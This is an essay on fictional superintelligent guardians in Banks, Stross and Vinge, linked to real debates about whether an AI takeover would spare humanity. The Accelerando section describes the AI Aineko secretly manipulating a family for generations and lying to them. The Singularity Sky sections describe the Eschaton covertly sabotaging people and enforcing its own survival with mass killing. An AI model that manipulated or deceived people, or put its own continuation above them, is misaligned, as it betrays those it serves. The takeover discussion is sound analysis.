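Banks's novella "The State of the Art", in the 1991 collection of the same name, shows how the comparison harms the planets that Contact leaves alone. In 1977 the Contact ship *Arbitrary* is secretly studying Earth. Diziet Sma, one of its human crew, is horrified by the poverty, the cruelty and the risk of nuclear war, and wants the Culture to step in. Her colleague Linter loves Earth and wants it left as it is. He has the ship remove his Culture enhancements so that he can live there as an ordinary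 man. Another crew member, Li, is a *Star Trek* fan who proposes destroying the planet with a tiny black hole.

The Culture decides to leave Earth alone, as the Prime Directive would require, but does so in order to use Earth as a control. Contact leaves some worlds alone so that it can tell whether its interference elsewhere does any good. Linter dies after muggers stab him in New York, and the ship departs.

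Sma complains that people will die whom the Culture could easily save. Statistics partly support her. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so if Contact already had 100 control planets, adding Earth would reduce the error by only about half a percent. That is a very small gain for leaving several billion people to their wars and famines. Contact could answer that the same reasoning would justify intervening on each of the other 100 in turn, until it had no controls and could no longer tell whether it was helping. Both points are sound, so Contact must choose how many planets to abandon for the sake of the rest.

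Contact doesn't tell the people of Earth that they are part of the experiment. John Ball disliked the version of his zoo hypothesis in which the keepers experiment on humanity, and this is a form of that version in which the experiment is to leave people alone. The arrangement apparently ends later, because an appendix to *Consider Phlebas* (1987) presents a history of the Idiran war from an information pack for Earth, approved by Contact and dated 2110.

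### The Chelgrian civil war

*Look to Windward* (2000) deals with an intervention that went wrong. The Chelgrians, a species descended from predators, had a rigid caste system, and the Culture secretly helped reformers into power to end it. The freed castes wanted revenge as well as equality, and the civil war that followed killed billions. The Culture then admitted that it had helped cause the war.

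Major Quilan, a Chelgrian soldier whose wife died in the war, travels to the Orbital Masaq', supposedly to persuade the exiled composer whose concert leads the residents to reinvent money to come home. His real mission is to destroy the Orbital's Hub and kill billions of its people. Some Chelgrians have Sublimed and made a real heaven for their dead, and they have told his superiors that the war's victims can't enter until somebody avenges them. The plotters have help from allies whom the novel never identifies.

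A device in Quilan's head holds a second Chelgrian mind, which guides him. That mind is secretly working for the Culture, so the Hub Mind knows about the plan and prevents it. The Hub Mind once commanded a warship in the Idiran war and is still tormented by the deaths it caused. Quilan no longer wants to live without his wife. He and the Hub Mind talk, and at the end of the concert they choose to die together. The Culture afterwards sends a machine that kills the leaders of the plot with deliberate cruelty.

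Contact's interventions can have an excellent average result and still include a war like this one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Contact intervenes on 1,000 planets. On 990 it saves a billion lives each, and on the other ten it starts wars that kill five billion each. The net gain is 940 billion lives, but 50 billion people have died in wars that Contact started for the general good, and nobody asked them to accept the risk. The Hub Mind seems to feel this, since it doesn't console itself with the average.

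### A fixed rule or case-by-case judgement

The political case for a fixed rule against interference draws on the history of empire. Powerful states have often said they were bringing civilization or freedom to the people they conquered, and some believed it. A ban makes it harder for a captain to present an ambition as a rescue. Richard Peltz's law review article *On a Wagon Train to Afghanistan* (2003) examines the limits of the Prime Directive, whose stated aim is to keep crews from bringing technology, knowledge and values to peoples who are not ready for them.

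Critics have made the same charge of imperialism against the Culture, and Norman reviews their arguments. Sherryl Vint thinks that any utopia is tempted to convert its neighbours, and that the Culture treats its own enlightened way of life as the standard for others. Patricia Kerslake argues that the Culture hardly needs force, because its success makes weaker societies want to join it and give up what made them different. David Farnell finds that the Culture has to violate its principle of individual freedom to survive among hostile civilizations. Banks rejected the word "empire" because empires exploit the people they take over, and the Culture doesn't want other societies' land or labour.

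Norman mostly sides with Banks. He points out that after the Culture defeated the Idirans, only a few of the survivors joined it, while many went into exile or set up independent habitats. This differs from conquest, but the Culture still watched the habitats and could change the terms on which the Idirans kept their way of life, so it could dominate them without exploiting them.

The case for judgement rests on preventable deaths, because a stronger people that can save a weaker one and doesn't is still deciding who lives. In "Dear Doctor" (2002), Archer's doctor finds a cure for a disease that will eventually wipe out the Valakians. Archer withholds it and leaves them medicine for their symptoms, partly so that another species on the planet, the Menk, can develop without them. He treats evolution as a plan he might spoil, but evolution follows no plan, and the Valakians had asked for help.

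Lawyers interviewed by Ars Technica in 2016 read the Prime Directive as a product of the Cold War and doubted that anyone could enforce it. The episodes support that doubt, since Starfleet's officers already exercise the judgement that the rule is supposed to deny them. In his article on Special Circumstances, which Norman also discusses, Chris Brown compares its missions to Western military intervention and calls the Culture a liberal utopia that shows what the West might become without scarcity. Unlike people in the West, however, the Culture's citizens pay no taxes for a war and lose no elections over one, so those who order a failed intervention suffer very little for it.

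A rule that let a guardian stop natural disasters but not reform societies could avoid some of the worst results of both policies. Sarjenka's planet and the village on Boraal II would survive, and the Culture would have left the Chelgrian caste system alone. Picard's worry about where helping would stop would be weaker, because an earthquake isn't anyone's political choice. But the Chelgrian caste system would also have remained in place, perhaps for centuries, and it is unclear whether the rule would allow a guardian to relieve a famine that a government had caused.

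The philosopher Janet Stemwedel, writing in Forbes in 2015, argued that sharing a universe requires a kind of reciprocity, in which people with simpler technology deserve the same moral consideration as anyone else. Starfleet and Contact both tend to decide what is good for a weaker people without asking them, but in "First Contact" (1991) Picard asks the Malcorians' leader, Durken. The Malcorians are about to invent warp drive, so Picard introduces himself and offers friendship. Durken likes him but decides that his people would take the news badly, so he slows down the warp programme and asks the *Enterprise* to leave. Picard would rather stay, but he goes, and the Malcorian public never learns of the offer.

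## The dismantled solar system of Accelerando

In Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005), people have no one they can ask to leave them alone, as the Malcorian leader asked Picard. The minds that take over the solar system don't explain themselves, and they dismantle planets for matter to think with. They leave the Earth intact for decades but never say they will keep it.

The novel follows the Macx family through the twenty-first century and beyond. Manfred Macx gives away business ideas and lives on favours. His ex-wife, Pamela, chases entrepreneurs for unpaid tax. Their daughter, Amber, rules a small state near Jupiter for a time, and her son, Sirhan, is a historian. Aineko, a robot toy cat that Manfred keeps upgrading, becomes more intelligent than any of them. Stross had been an overworked programmer at a dotcom start-up, and he told AFP that he was trying to bottle up the future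 shock he was living with.

### From Mercury to the brown dwarfs

By the 2050s, a consortium of energy brokers has broken up Mercury, the first planet to be dismantled, into a swarm of tiny solar-powered computers. As more planets are broken up, the swarm grows into a Matrioshka brain, a set of nested shells of computronium (matter rearranged to compute) around the Sun. Most of the early builders remember being human. About 80% of the ten billion people alive take part in the change, and many become uploads, software copies of human minds. The first shells have a gap along the plane of the planets' orbits, so sunlight still reaches the Earth.

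By the 2070s, Venus, Mars and the Moon are being dismantled too. The narrator compares the Earth, "preserved for now", to a "picturesque historic building stranded in an industrial park". A decade later, the half-built shells block so much sunlight that the Earth's plants are dying. Most people with bodies still live on the planet, but space elevators around the equator are lifting material off it. Refugees have already moved all of Brussels to Saturn. The rest of the Earth's surface will follow, and then the new minds will "core the planet like an apple".

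The refugees' cities on Saturn float on hydrogen balloons as big as continents. Several million people live there, with free food, housing and monster trucks. Stross refers to "the wildlife preserves of the outer system". The minds nearer the Sun keep sending reconstructed people to Saturn, made from the writings of the dead and the genes of their relatives, and nobody knows why. Eventually one arrives every second, and Manfred's circle fears that the minds are using the arrivals as antibodies, to split the refugees into factions that will kill each other.

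Amber runs for office on a plan to build a starship and leave. Her opponents want to stay as long as possible and then retreat to the icy bodies beyond Neptune. Manfred has arranged a lifeboat, a three-kilometre-long starship that is an uploaded lobster. Decades earlier he helped a group of uploaded lobsters escape from Earth, and they have since found the seed of a router, an alien device that connects distant star systems.

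The novel's last chapter, *Survivor* (2005), is set about 180 years after the emigration. Humans live in spinning cylinders around brown dwarfs, dim objects too small to shine like ordinary stars, and travel between them through wormholes taken from the routers. No one with a physical body can live in the old solar system any more.

### Economics 2.0 and the Vile Offspring

People lose much of their power through trade. Money lets a baker sell bread to someone who has nothing the baker wants, and an option goes a step further by giving its holder the right to make a trade later. Economics 2.0 replaces both with something "based on the parameterized desires and subjective experiential values of the players". Roughly, traders deal in detailed models of what each one wants and how each result would feel.

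Suppose a woman sells her house in such a market. The buyer can model her well enough to find the lowest offer she would accept, and perhaps to make her pleased with it, while she has no useful model of the buyer. According to the guide that newcomers receive on Saturn, she could take part properly only after "dehumanizing cognitive surgery", so she would have to stop being a baseline human to catch up with the new minds.

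Crooked Timber's *Concluding Unscientific Posthuman to the Singularitarian Fragments* (2009) calls Economics 2.0 the novel's most hilarious idea, and quotes a line saying that it "eats the original conscious instigators". In the novel, Amber thinks that civilizations which rebuild their planets as computers usually end up with such an economy, and that it wipes out the people who made it. The version of her who stayed at home while she travelled to the stars died in its aftermath.

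The refugees use the name Vile Offspring for the minds that now run the inner system. The latest generation is less hostile than earlier ones but harder to understand. The narrator compares people to tapeworms, which have about a thousand neurons to a human's hundred billion and can't follow their host's conversations.

Minds inside Economics 2.0 aren't safe either. When bailiffs chase Amber to Saturn, Pamela, by then old and tired of life, meets them with a fake Aineko that contains an alien pyramid scheme. The bailiffs take it, and she dies in an explosion soon after. The scheme spreads through Economics 2.0 and starts an arms race that makes the system obsolete.

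### Matter that nobody wants yet

The refugees on Saturn have neither the exemption that Williamson's Sledge had written into the humanoids' brain nor the affection that the Culture's citizens get from the Minds. Their city promises to defend them, but the refugees are only making that promise to each other. The newcomers' guide lists some actions that are legal but stupid, including buying title to a planet and signing a contract with anyone who runs Economics 2.0. When Amber wonders why the Vile Offspring don't simply say what they want, her colleague Rita answers that they would be speaking to tapeworms. The Eschaton, a superintelligence in two other novels by Stross, at least tells people what it forbids.

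People survive only where their matter isn't worth collecting yet. Amber explains that fast minds stay close to home because any distance cuts them off from other minds. A signal from the Sun takes about 80 minutes to reach Saturn. For a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person, waiting for the reply would feel like 300 years. The refugees settle at a brown dwarf about three light-years away, and waiting for a reply from there would feel like six million years.

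This gives humans a refuge as long as every mind near the Sun thinks the trip isn't worth making. On LessWrong, a forum where people discuss the risks of AI, the post *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story* presents the novel's future as about the most hopeful one plausible if many powers compete and nobody builds a friendly superintelligence strong enough to set permanent safeguards. But the poster doubts that every mind would stay away, and thinks a single expansionist one would be enough to put all available matter under attack, including the matter around brown dwarfs.

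One commenter defended the novel's logic by arguing that the economy would have changed a billion times before a probe reached another star, so nobody would profit from sending one. The same commenter then countered that an impatient mind could sell its claim on a distant star to a slightly more patient buyer, who could sell it to another, and so on until the probe arrives. The poster also asked whether nobody would rather rule an empty system than live in the slums of a Matrioshka brain.

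The objection gets stronger as the number of minds grows. If there are a thousand independent minds, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going out to collect matter, the chance that at least one goes is about 63 percent. An indifferent mind may leave people alone, but its indifference gives it no reason to stop another mind from coming for their matter.

### What Aineko does and wants

Aineko is the closest thing the refugees have to a guardian. On Saturn it is the city's executive, and it does the job better than the expert systems people designed for that purpose. The city is a democracy, so in theory the cat works for the citizens. Manfred also wants Aineko for the journey, because the refugees must pay for their passage and need a negotiator who understands Economics 2.0 but doesn't want to stay near the Vile Offspring. Aineko arranges the first human habitats at the brown dwarf,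 then leaves through the routers with copies of several Macxes.

In the last chapter, Aineko returns to New Japan, a habitat where Sirhan and Rita, now married, are raising a seven-year-old clone of Manfred called Manni. A message has arrived from the far edge of the router network, apparently from the copy of Manfred who went there. It offers Aineko a route to the great minds at the edge of the observable universe, but Aineko thinks it may be a trap. Aineko wants to run a fresh copy of Manfred in a sealed simulation, let him examine the message for what may feel like a lifetime or two, and extract only a yes or no. It will then destroy everything else in the simulation, including the copy.

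When Manfred asks whether the copy could live, Aineko says no, because a copy that expected to be rescued for saying yes would have a motive to say yes, and because anything larger than one bit of information could carry an attack. Aineko also refuses to use its existing model of Manfred, because that model contains too much information about Aineko.

In return, it offers to leave the family alone for good and to give Manfred a new Pamela, whom it has reconstructed. It tells them it pushed the couple apart because "A contented Manfred is an idle Manfred", and that doing so got several more good pieces of work out of him. It says their memories are accurate, but that it manipulated how they felt about what happened. It calls the Macxes interesting pets and says breeding them is a good hobby, though limited by their refusal to stop being human.

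Sirhan already knows that Aineko plans its conversations so that people do what it wants and believe it was their own idea. Special Circumstances treated Gurgeh this way for one mission, but Aineko has done it to the Macx family for generations. It was secretly managing them even while they voted, emigrated and founded new homes.

Manfred agrees to the offer while Pamela is still urging him to refuse. Manni then kills the body of the cat, Aineko, with his third arm, which ends in a scythe of bone. Manfred believes Aineko provoked the attack deliberately, to give the family the satisfaction of getting rid of it. He and Pamela decide to try again and go off together to see how their descendants are coping with "their sudden freedom".

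### Stross's comment on the survivors

A commenter on the LessWrong post who introduces himself as Charlie Stross says the poster missed a key point. He says that Aineko is the narrator and is not benevolent, and that the survivors in the final chapter are simulations it runs for its own reasons. He adds that most of humanity is dead by chapter eight.

The commenter's identification as the novel's author rests on his own word, but it is probably right. The poster accepted it, and the commenter went on to describe an overdue space opera that he had begun in 2015. He dates the writing of the stories to 1998–2003, while the novel's closing line gives June 1999 to April 2004. An author could easily misremember the dates twenty years later.

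The novel supports some of what he says. Aineko's account of its hobby settles the question of benevolence, and the narrator, who calls the reader "little tapeworm", sounds very much like the cat. The claim about simulations is less secure because it isn't stated in either of the last two chapters. There are only hints, such as a description of Manfred's surroundings as "meatspace, or a reasonable simulation thereof". At the end Manfred says only that this version of him thinks he's here.

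However, Aineko complains in *Survivor* that it can't steal a copy of Manfred from the temple where New Japan stores its dead, and it goes to great trouble to get one. That would be odd if Aineko were running the temple and everyone in it. The comment also seems to exaggerate the deaths. The narrator counts eleven billion people in chapter seven and still six billion in chapter eight, not including copies and simulations.

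But if the cat is telling the story, those figures and that complaint are only as reliable as the cat, and Pamela warns Manfred that it lies. Stross's explanation is consistent with the text, but a reader could not have established it from the text alone. If he is right, Aineko never found the refugees a home, and the remaining humans are a collection inside one mind, unaware of what they are used for, like the people in Dan Simmons's *Hyperion* novels.

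### The price of sparing the Earth

The Vile Offspring could have left the Earth alone, and the price depends on what they would have had to leave. The sunlight is very cheap. The Earth catches the light that falls on its disc, while the Sun's whole output spreads over a sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit. If *R* is the Earth's radius (6,371 km) and *d* its distance from the Sun (149.6 million km), the share is

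π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

Preserving the Earth would set aside a much larger share of the available matter than of the available sunlight. The novel puts the mass of all the planets at about 2 × 10²⁷ kg, and the Earth's is 6 × 10²⁴ kg, or 0.3 percent. (Astronomers put the total nearer 2.7 × 10²⁷ kg, which would lower the share to 0.22 percent.) By the novel's figure, the Earth's share of the matter is almost seven million times its share of the sunlight.

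The table compares these shares with two others and converts each into the same share of a $170 billion fortune. The figure for the habitats is based on ten billion people with 1,000 tonnes of matter each, an invented but fairly generous allowance. The belt is a gap in the shells like the one in the novel, just wide enough to keep the Earth lit all year.

| What the minds leave | Share they give up | Same share of $170 billion |
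|---|---|---|
| Habitats for ten billion people | 5 parts in a trillion of planetary mass | 85 cents |
| The sunlight that reaches the Earth | 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output | $77 |
| A permanent belt of sunlight along the Earth's orbit | At least 43 parts in a million of the Sun's output | $7 million |
| The Earth itself | 0.3 percent of planetary mass | $510 million |

Leaving the Earth intact would be an even bigger sacrifice for minds that want material quickly. In the novel, they can dismantle a rocky planet in decades but need thousands of years for the gas giants. The Earth has slightly more mass than Mercury, Venus, Mars and the Moon combined, so leaving it intact means giving up about half of the readily available rock.

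The Vile Offspring's choices don't track how much they would give up by sparing each item in the table. They leave the Earth's matter in place for decades, although this is the largest sacrifice listed, and they block its sunlight, although letting it through would take almost nothing from them. A guardian trying to save the planet with the least sacrifice would do the opposite. The Earth lasts as long as it does because the Vile Offspring haven't reached it yet, and they block the light without thinking about the plants, which die.

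### Yudkowsky and his critics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had objected to people living alongside the Culture's Minds, based a 2024 essay, "The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight", on the second figure in the table. He pointed out that Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion, would not give a stranger $77 just because it was such a small part of his wealth. On this view, the small amount of sunlight Earth needs helps only if a superintelligence already has some reason to spare it.

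Several critics thought that a superintelligence might have a reason to spare people. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on the essay that it argued only against trade as such a reason. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt developed the point in "Notes on fatalities from AI takeover" (2025). He argued that keeping people alive would take so few of an AI's resources that even a slight preference for doing so might be enough, though many people could still die while it was taking power or building its industry.

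The table supports this reply in one respect, because an AI that cares about people doesn't have to leave them a planet. It could move them into habitats, which would take far fewer resources than leaving them their sunlight. But an AI that cares only slightly may also settle for something that needs fewer resources than living people. According to the novel, a gram of computronium can simulate all of a person's possible experiences in minutes. At a gram each, the minds could store ten billion people in 10,000 tonnes and take the Earth anyway.

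Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if an AI wanted pets, humans as they are would probably not be the best ones it could have. Aineko behaves much as they would expect, since it likes the Macxes and spends generations breeding better ones. The Vile Offspring also show some interest in people. They use valuable computing power to recreate the dead, including a nervous author from Rhode Island called Howard, and then send them to Saturn while preparing to take the Earth apart.

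Shlegeris and Greenblatt's argument requires an AI that slightly prefers that living people carry on in ways they would choose. The real disagreement is over whether training would produce such an AI, and calculations about sunlight can't settle that.

Trade is the other possible reason for superintelligences to preserve humans. Yudkowsky rejected the idea that comparative advantage would protect people, noting that it hadn't kept horses from the glue factory once cars arrived. Trade also fails to protect people in the widgets and gadgets example from the argument about Banks's Minds, and in Economics 2.0, where they have almost nothing to sell.

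David Matolcsi proposed a stranger bargain in "You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life" (2024). If humanity builds a friendly superintelligence, it could later simulate AIs that think they have taken over, and reward the ones that spare people. An AI that had really taken over couldn't be sure it wasn't in one of these simulations, so it might spare the Earth as insurance.

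The bargain depends heavily on how much the AI must give up. Suppose the reward is worth 1 percent of a solar system. Sparing the sunlight is then worthwhile if the AI sees even one chance in 22 million that it is in such a simulation, but sparing the whole planet requires a chance of about 23 percent. The AI must also believe that somebody will keep the promise, and the refugees on Saturn have no way to convince the Vile Offspring of this.

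Manfred has something to trade because Aineko needs a person to check its message and can't trust its own copy of him. In exchange, he gets his family's freedom. But Aineko needs only one copy of him, and once it has that, it needs nothing more from anyone in New Japan.

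## The Eschaton and its single prohibition

In Charles Stross's *Singularity Sky* (2003), a superintelligence called the Eschaton states what it wants in a few lines, unlike the Vile Offspring in his later novel *Accelerando*, who never tell anyone what they want. The two novels are set in separate futures. In *Singularity Sky*, soon after the Earth's population passes ten billion, nine people in ten vanish in a single day because the Eschaton has moved them to planets around other stars. It leaves the same message on the Earth and on a monument on every settled world. The message says that the Eschaton is not their god, but is descended from them and exists in their future. It forbids one thing: "Thou shalt not violate causality within my historic light cone. Or else."

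Violating causality means making an effect come before its cause, as a time traveller does. The Eschaton's historic light cone includes every place and time from which light could have reached it, so the ban covers anything that could have affected its history. People may do anything else. The Eschaton even gives the settlers cornucopia machines, which can make or copy almost any object.

### How a reply can arrive before the question

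The ban matters because people in the novel have faster-than-light starships. In Einstein's theory of relativity, two people moving relative to each other disagree about which distant events are happening now, and neither is wrong. This causes no problems when signals travel no faster than light, but faster signals can allow a reply to arrive before the original message was sent.

Suppose a ship leaves the Earth at 80 percent of the speed of light, and both have radios that work instantly. When ten years have passed on the Earth, it sends the ship a question. A moving clock runs slow, in this case at 0.6 of the normal rate, so the ship's clock shows six years when the question arrives. But from the ship's point of view the Earth is moving, so the Earth's clock is the slow one and shows only 3.6 years at that moment. If the ship replies at once, its answer reaches the Earth 6.4 years before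 the question was sent.

The gap equals the distance in light-years times the ship's speed as a fraction of the speed of light (8 × 0.8 = 6.4). For a ship moving away at the same speed but 200 light-years out, it would be 160 years. *Singularity Sky* takes place about 150 years after the Eschaton appeared, so such a reply could reach people who could still switch off the computers the Eschaton grew from. A fast enough ship could carry a bomb instead. Black Gate's *You Will Know—Singularity! Singularity Sky by Charles Stross* explains that the Eschaton acts against time travel to stop anyone from changing the past and preventing its creation.

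A single faster-than-light jump does not create a paradox. A paradox needs two trips or signals, each instantaneous in a different reference frame. If every starship used the same frame, nobody could get home before leaving. The Eschaton can therefore allow travel between the stars and ban only paths that loop back into their own past, which physicists call closed timelike curves. In Lebkowsky's *Charlie Stross, Singularity Sky* (2003), an online discussion with readers, Stross described the Eschaton partly as a way to reconcile faster-than-light travel with causality. He also rated his setting as "not very" plausible.

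The Eschaton breaks its own rule against causality violation. Artificial intelligence in the novel overtakes humans by sending information into its own past, and the wormholes that moved the settlers took them back one year for every light-year of distance. A colony 1,000 light-years away therefore began 1,000 years before its founders vanished from Earth. A radio signal sent at its founding would reach Earth on the day they left, too late to warn them. But if the colonists had built a starship after 600 years, and it made the trip quickly by Earth's calendar, it would have arrived 400 years before the deportation. Blogcritics explains the deportation as an attempt to make causality violation less likely. If so, the method was strange, because it gave people with a reason to resent the Eschaton thousands of years of extra history.

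### The New Republic's fleet

The New Republic is one of the societies that grew up under the Eschaton's prohibition. After a civil war, the winners destroyed its last cornucopia machine and set up a feudal state with secret police. The state keeps most people at the technological level of late nineteenth-century Europe.

The Festival, a travelling civilization of uploaded minds, arrives at Rochard's World, a colony of the New Republic, and drops telephones from orbit. Anyone who tells it something new can have whatever they ask for. Burya Rubenstein, an exiled revolutionary, trades a political tract for a cornucopia machine, and within days nobody needs money or the government. The changes soon come too fast for his revolution as well. The colony's governor wishes to be a boy again and comes to regret it, while other people turn into zombies or stop being human.

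The New Republic takes this for an invasion and sends its fleet. Its admirals plan to jump thousands of years into the future and loop back to reach Rochard's World before the Festival is ready. Two people from Earth are on the flagship. Rachel Mansour is a United Nations agent who wants to prevent the loop, and Martin Springfield is an engineer upgrading the ships' drives. Martin has introduced an error of 16 microseconds into the drive software, so the fleet jumps four thousand years ahead but comes back slightly late. Rachel and Martin, who have fallen in love, escape in a lifeboat before the Festival's automated defences eat the ships. They rescue Vassily, a young secret policeman who was sucked into space while trying to stop them, and tell him that the Festival's arrival was not an attack.

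The Festival eventually moves on. Some colonists return to imperial rule under officers who survived the battle. Rubenstein and the others settle in another city, where Rachel and Martin run a shop offering "access to tools and ideas" until they can go home.

### Inspectors, a saboteur and exploding stars

People do much of the Eschaton's policing for it because they are afraid of it. Earth sells advanced technology to the colonies, and according to Fourmilab, the terms of sale let Rachel check that the New Republic doesn't use it in a way that would provoke the Eschaton into retaliating against either of them. She works for the United Nations, which isn't a world government, since only 900 of Earth's 15,000 political communities belong to it. A passage in Kara.Reviews' *Review of Singularity Sky* describes it as the body that handles vaccination, trade agreements and insurance against major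 disasters. Rachel's checks fit with this work because everybody has an interest in preventing the disaster of angering the Eschaton.

The inspector doesn't know that the engineer, Martin, works for the Eschaton. Using the name Herman, it has employed him for ten years, and his orders are to sabotage the time loop just enough to make it seem unworkable. If the ships had blown up on departure, the admirals might have looked for a traitor and tried again, whereas a late arrival suggests that the tactic itself is flawed. So even the Eschaton, which states its one rule on public monuments, secretly manipulates people to enforce it.

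The Eschaton's last resort is mass killing. Fourmilab lists punishments ranging from hitting a planet with an object moving at nearly the speed of light to blowing up a star and sterilizing the region around it. Strange Horizons notes that the Eschaton destroys any civilization that even experiments with travel into the past. It has to act before an attempt succeeds, since a success would leave no Eschaton to carry out the punishment.

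### What a single rule does well

Colonists can read on the monument what the Eschaton forbids, so they can be sure that it doesn't care how they build their houses or whom they vote for. People living under Williamson's humanoids, by contrast, can't guess what they will lose next.

The threat is also easy to believe, because blowing up a star does the Eschaton little harm and hesitating could end its existence. People know it wants to protect that existence, so they don't have to trust its kindness or follow its reasoning.

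The New Republic knew the rule and went ahead anyway. Its admirals hoped to stay just within the limit, but the message doesn't define that limit, and no court could have told them where it lay. The clear wording and terrible penalty didn't deter them, so a hidden saboteur had to stop them.

Self-preservation explains the Eschaton's prohibition, but not the freedom that people have in everything else. Once the Eschaton exists, it has no obvious need for humans, and every inventive colony is a small danger to it. If it cared only about survival, killing everyone would have been safer than handing out planets and cornucopia machines. It must have some other reason, not stated on its monuments, to keep people alive, and their safety depends on that reason.

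### What it permits and whom it punishes

The New Republic can censor books, exile its critics and deny most women a public life without breaking the Eschaton's rule. The cornucopia machines might have protected people from such a state, but the Eschaton did nothing when the regime destroyed the last one. Rachel, a human, tried to intervene by secretly carrying a cornucopia machine for Rubenstein to weaken the regime's hold on the colony, but the Festival made her gift unnecessary. Stross told Lebkowsky's readers that access to tools and ideas is a good start but can't guarantee freedom alone. He added that most people on Rochard's World drifted back to the life they knew because the new inventions were unreliable and could kill them.

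The Eschaton also does not protect people from other powerful visitors. The Festival upended a whole society, in effect by accident, but the Eschaton did not object because the Festival broke no causal law.

The punishments are much harder to defend than this neglect. A farmer on Rochard's World has never heard of a closed timelike curve, and his government would arrest anyone who tried to teach him. He can't vote out the admirals. If their time loop had succeeded, he could have died for it, along with uninvolved people in nearby systems. Light from an exploding star takes years to reach the next one, so some of the neighbours might escape. Rachel fears the fleet's plan will force people to evacuate many settled worlds.

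The best argument for collective punishment is that it gives the neighbours a reason to step in. If the Eschaton killed only the guilty, Earth could sell the New Republic a drive and ignore what happened next. Because Earth may suffer too, it sends an inspector. But the threat works only on people who have some power over the offender, such as a government that sells it technology. Killing a farmer who couldn't have stopped anyone adds nothing. The Eschaton can place an agent on an enemy flagship and correct a war plan by microseconds, so it could probably find a narrower punishment than a supernova in some cases.

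The arrangement also began with a crime against about nine billion people, whom the Eschaton moved to new planets without giving them a chance to refuse. They hadn't broken its rule, because nobody had yet told them about it. The Earth lost most of its population overnight, and its economy and governments collapsed. Sauve, in *Iron Sunrise, Charles Stross*, finds this future upsetting because it restarts human history and revives ethnic conflicts on dozens of worlds, with hardly anyone impartial to mediate. The settlers' descendants can travel between the stars and visit the Earth, but they can't reach anywhere outside the Eschaton's claim.

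### A rival god in *Iron Sunrise*

In the sequel, *Iron Sunrise* (2004), the star of a prosperous planet called Moscow explodes, killing everyone there. Stars of its type don't explode by themselves, so somebody must have blown it up, apparently with a weapon that violates causality.

According to Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2018), Moscow had a fleet of slower-than-light ships, nearly impossible to detect, meant to avenge an attack on the planet. The ships are now heading for New Dresden, which had only a trade dispute with Moscow, and in thirty-five years they will kill any of its 800 million people who haven't left. Two of Moscow's surviving ambassadors can recall the ships by sending codes together, but three can send a code that makes the attack irrevocable. Someone is murdering the ambassadors, and Rachel and Martin set out to protect those who remain.

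Moscow built its deterrent on the same principle as the Eschaton's, and the novel shows how such a system can fail. The ships will kill people who had no part in the crime because of a suspicion formed in the first hours after the disaster. The Eschaton presumably makes fewer mistakes. But when a guardian punishes a whole planet for a forbidden experiment, an enemy could gain a great deal by planting the equipment there for the guardian to find.

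Wednesday, a girl who grew up on one of Moscow's space stations, has had an invisible friend called Herman since childhood. He advises her through her implants and sometimes asks for a favour. She runs one last errand for him before her family leaves the station. Later, attackers who seem to want what she found on that errand kill her family, and Herman helps her escape on a passenger liner. He is kind to her, but the danger came from work she did for the Eschaton as a teenager without knowing its purpose.

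The main villains are the ReMastered, whom Stross called "space nazi types" when he announced the book. They believe in a future god of their own that will surpass the Eschaton. Fourmilab's review also mentions their technology for extracting people's brains. The Eschaton does not mention rival superintelligences in its rule, but a rival could do what the Eschaton most fears. According to TV Tropes, the Eschaton perceives time non-linearly and is worried because it has no memories of the ReMastered from the future. A Goodreads reader regrets that we will probably never learn why the Eschaton lost contact with its future self.

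This is also bad for the humans, because everything the Eschaton allows them depends on its survival. The message on the monuments implied that it would always be there, since it already existed in the humans' future. If the ReMastered's god replaced it, their new guardian would be made by men who think most of humanity worthless, and no agreement with the Eschaton would carry over. Even people who hate the deportation and the exploding stars still have good reason to help the Eschaton win. DD-B (2005), in *Book Note*, points out that the novel never resolves the threat.

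### Why there was no third novel

Stross said on his blog in 2010 that his mistakes in *Iron Sunrise* had left the universe of the two novels "broken", so he would write no more novels set in it. A reader's note in *Charles Stross's Eschaton novels* (2013) recommends a later article by Stross on the subject, and summarizes it as admitting that he had painted himself into a corner.

The Eschaton was probably part of the difficulty. A mind that receives information from its own future should see every enemy coming, so a writer who wants a real threat has to keep it from foreseeing that threat and explain why it couldn't. If the ReMastered are going to win, the Eschaton's message from the future should never have appeared, and if they are going to lose, the Eschaton should remember beating them.

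Stross had already planned the next book, with the working title *Space Pirates of KPMG*, after the accounting firm. It would have returned to the New Republic ten years later, with its economy in ruins and its navy unpaid. Some crews would have turned to violent piracy and clashed with established pirates, who prefer to board a ship, audit its cargo and profit by trading on what they learn.

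## Technology ceilings built into physics

In Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), nobody has to forbid dangerous machines, because they don't work in much of the galaxy. The Eschaton in Stross's novels, by contrast, has to employ agents and blow up stars because people can break its rule. Karl Schroeder and Liu Cixin also wrote about technology ceilings built into physics. People in these novels often find a way to move the ceiling or get around it, though it looks safer than a promise because a guardian can't change its mind about a law of nature. In one case, an enemy uses the ceiling as a weapon.

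### The Zones of Thought

Vinge divides the Milky Way into four Zones of Thought, nested regions where physics allows different degrees of intelligence and speed. The Unthinking Depths surround the core, and a ship's crew there would become too stupid to turn the ship around. In the Slow Zone, the next region out, which includes Earth, people can think but machines can't, and nothing travels faster than light. The Beyond, farther out, has antigravity, faster-than-light ships and machines about as intelligent as people. The Powers, superintelligences that grew out of civilizations in the Beyond, live in the outermost region, the Transcend.

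Clute (2020) traces the idea to Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954), in which the solar system drifts out of a region of space that had limited everyone's intelligence. Vinge turned this event into a geography, in which the limits on intelligence depend on location. *A Book to Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction* (2017) explains that this also let him avoid depicting a future he thought nobody could describe.

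A Power can't descend to the Slow Zone and take over, because its mind depends on processes that run only in the Transcend. It also can't steer a machine there remotely, because faster-than-light messages don't cross the boundary. *Two Vernor Vinge Book Reviews* quotes a character who compares the lower Zones to the deep sea and the Powers to beings at the surface. The character calls the abyss "a relatively safe place", but adds that the Powers sometimes poison its upper levels. Things that only the factories at the top can make also drift down, and some still work below.

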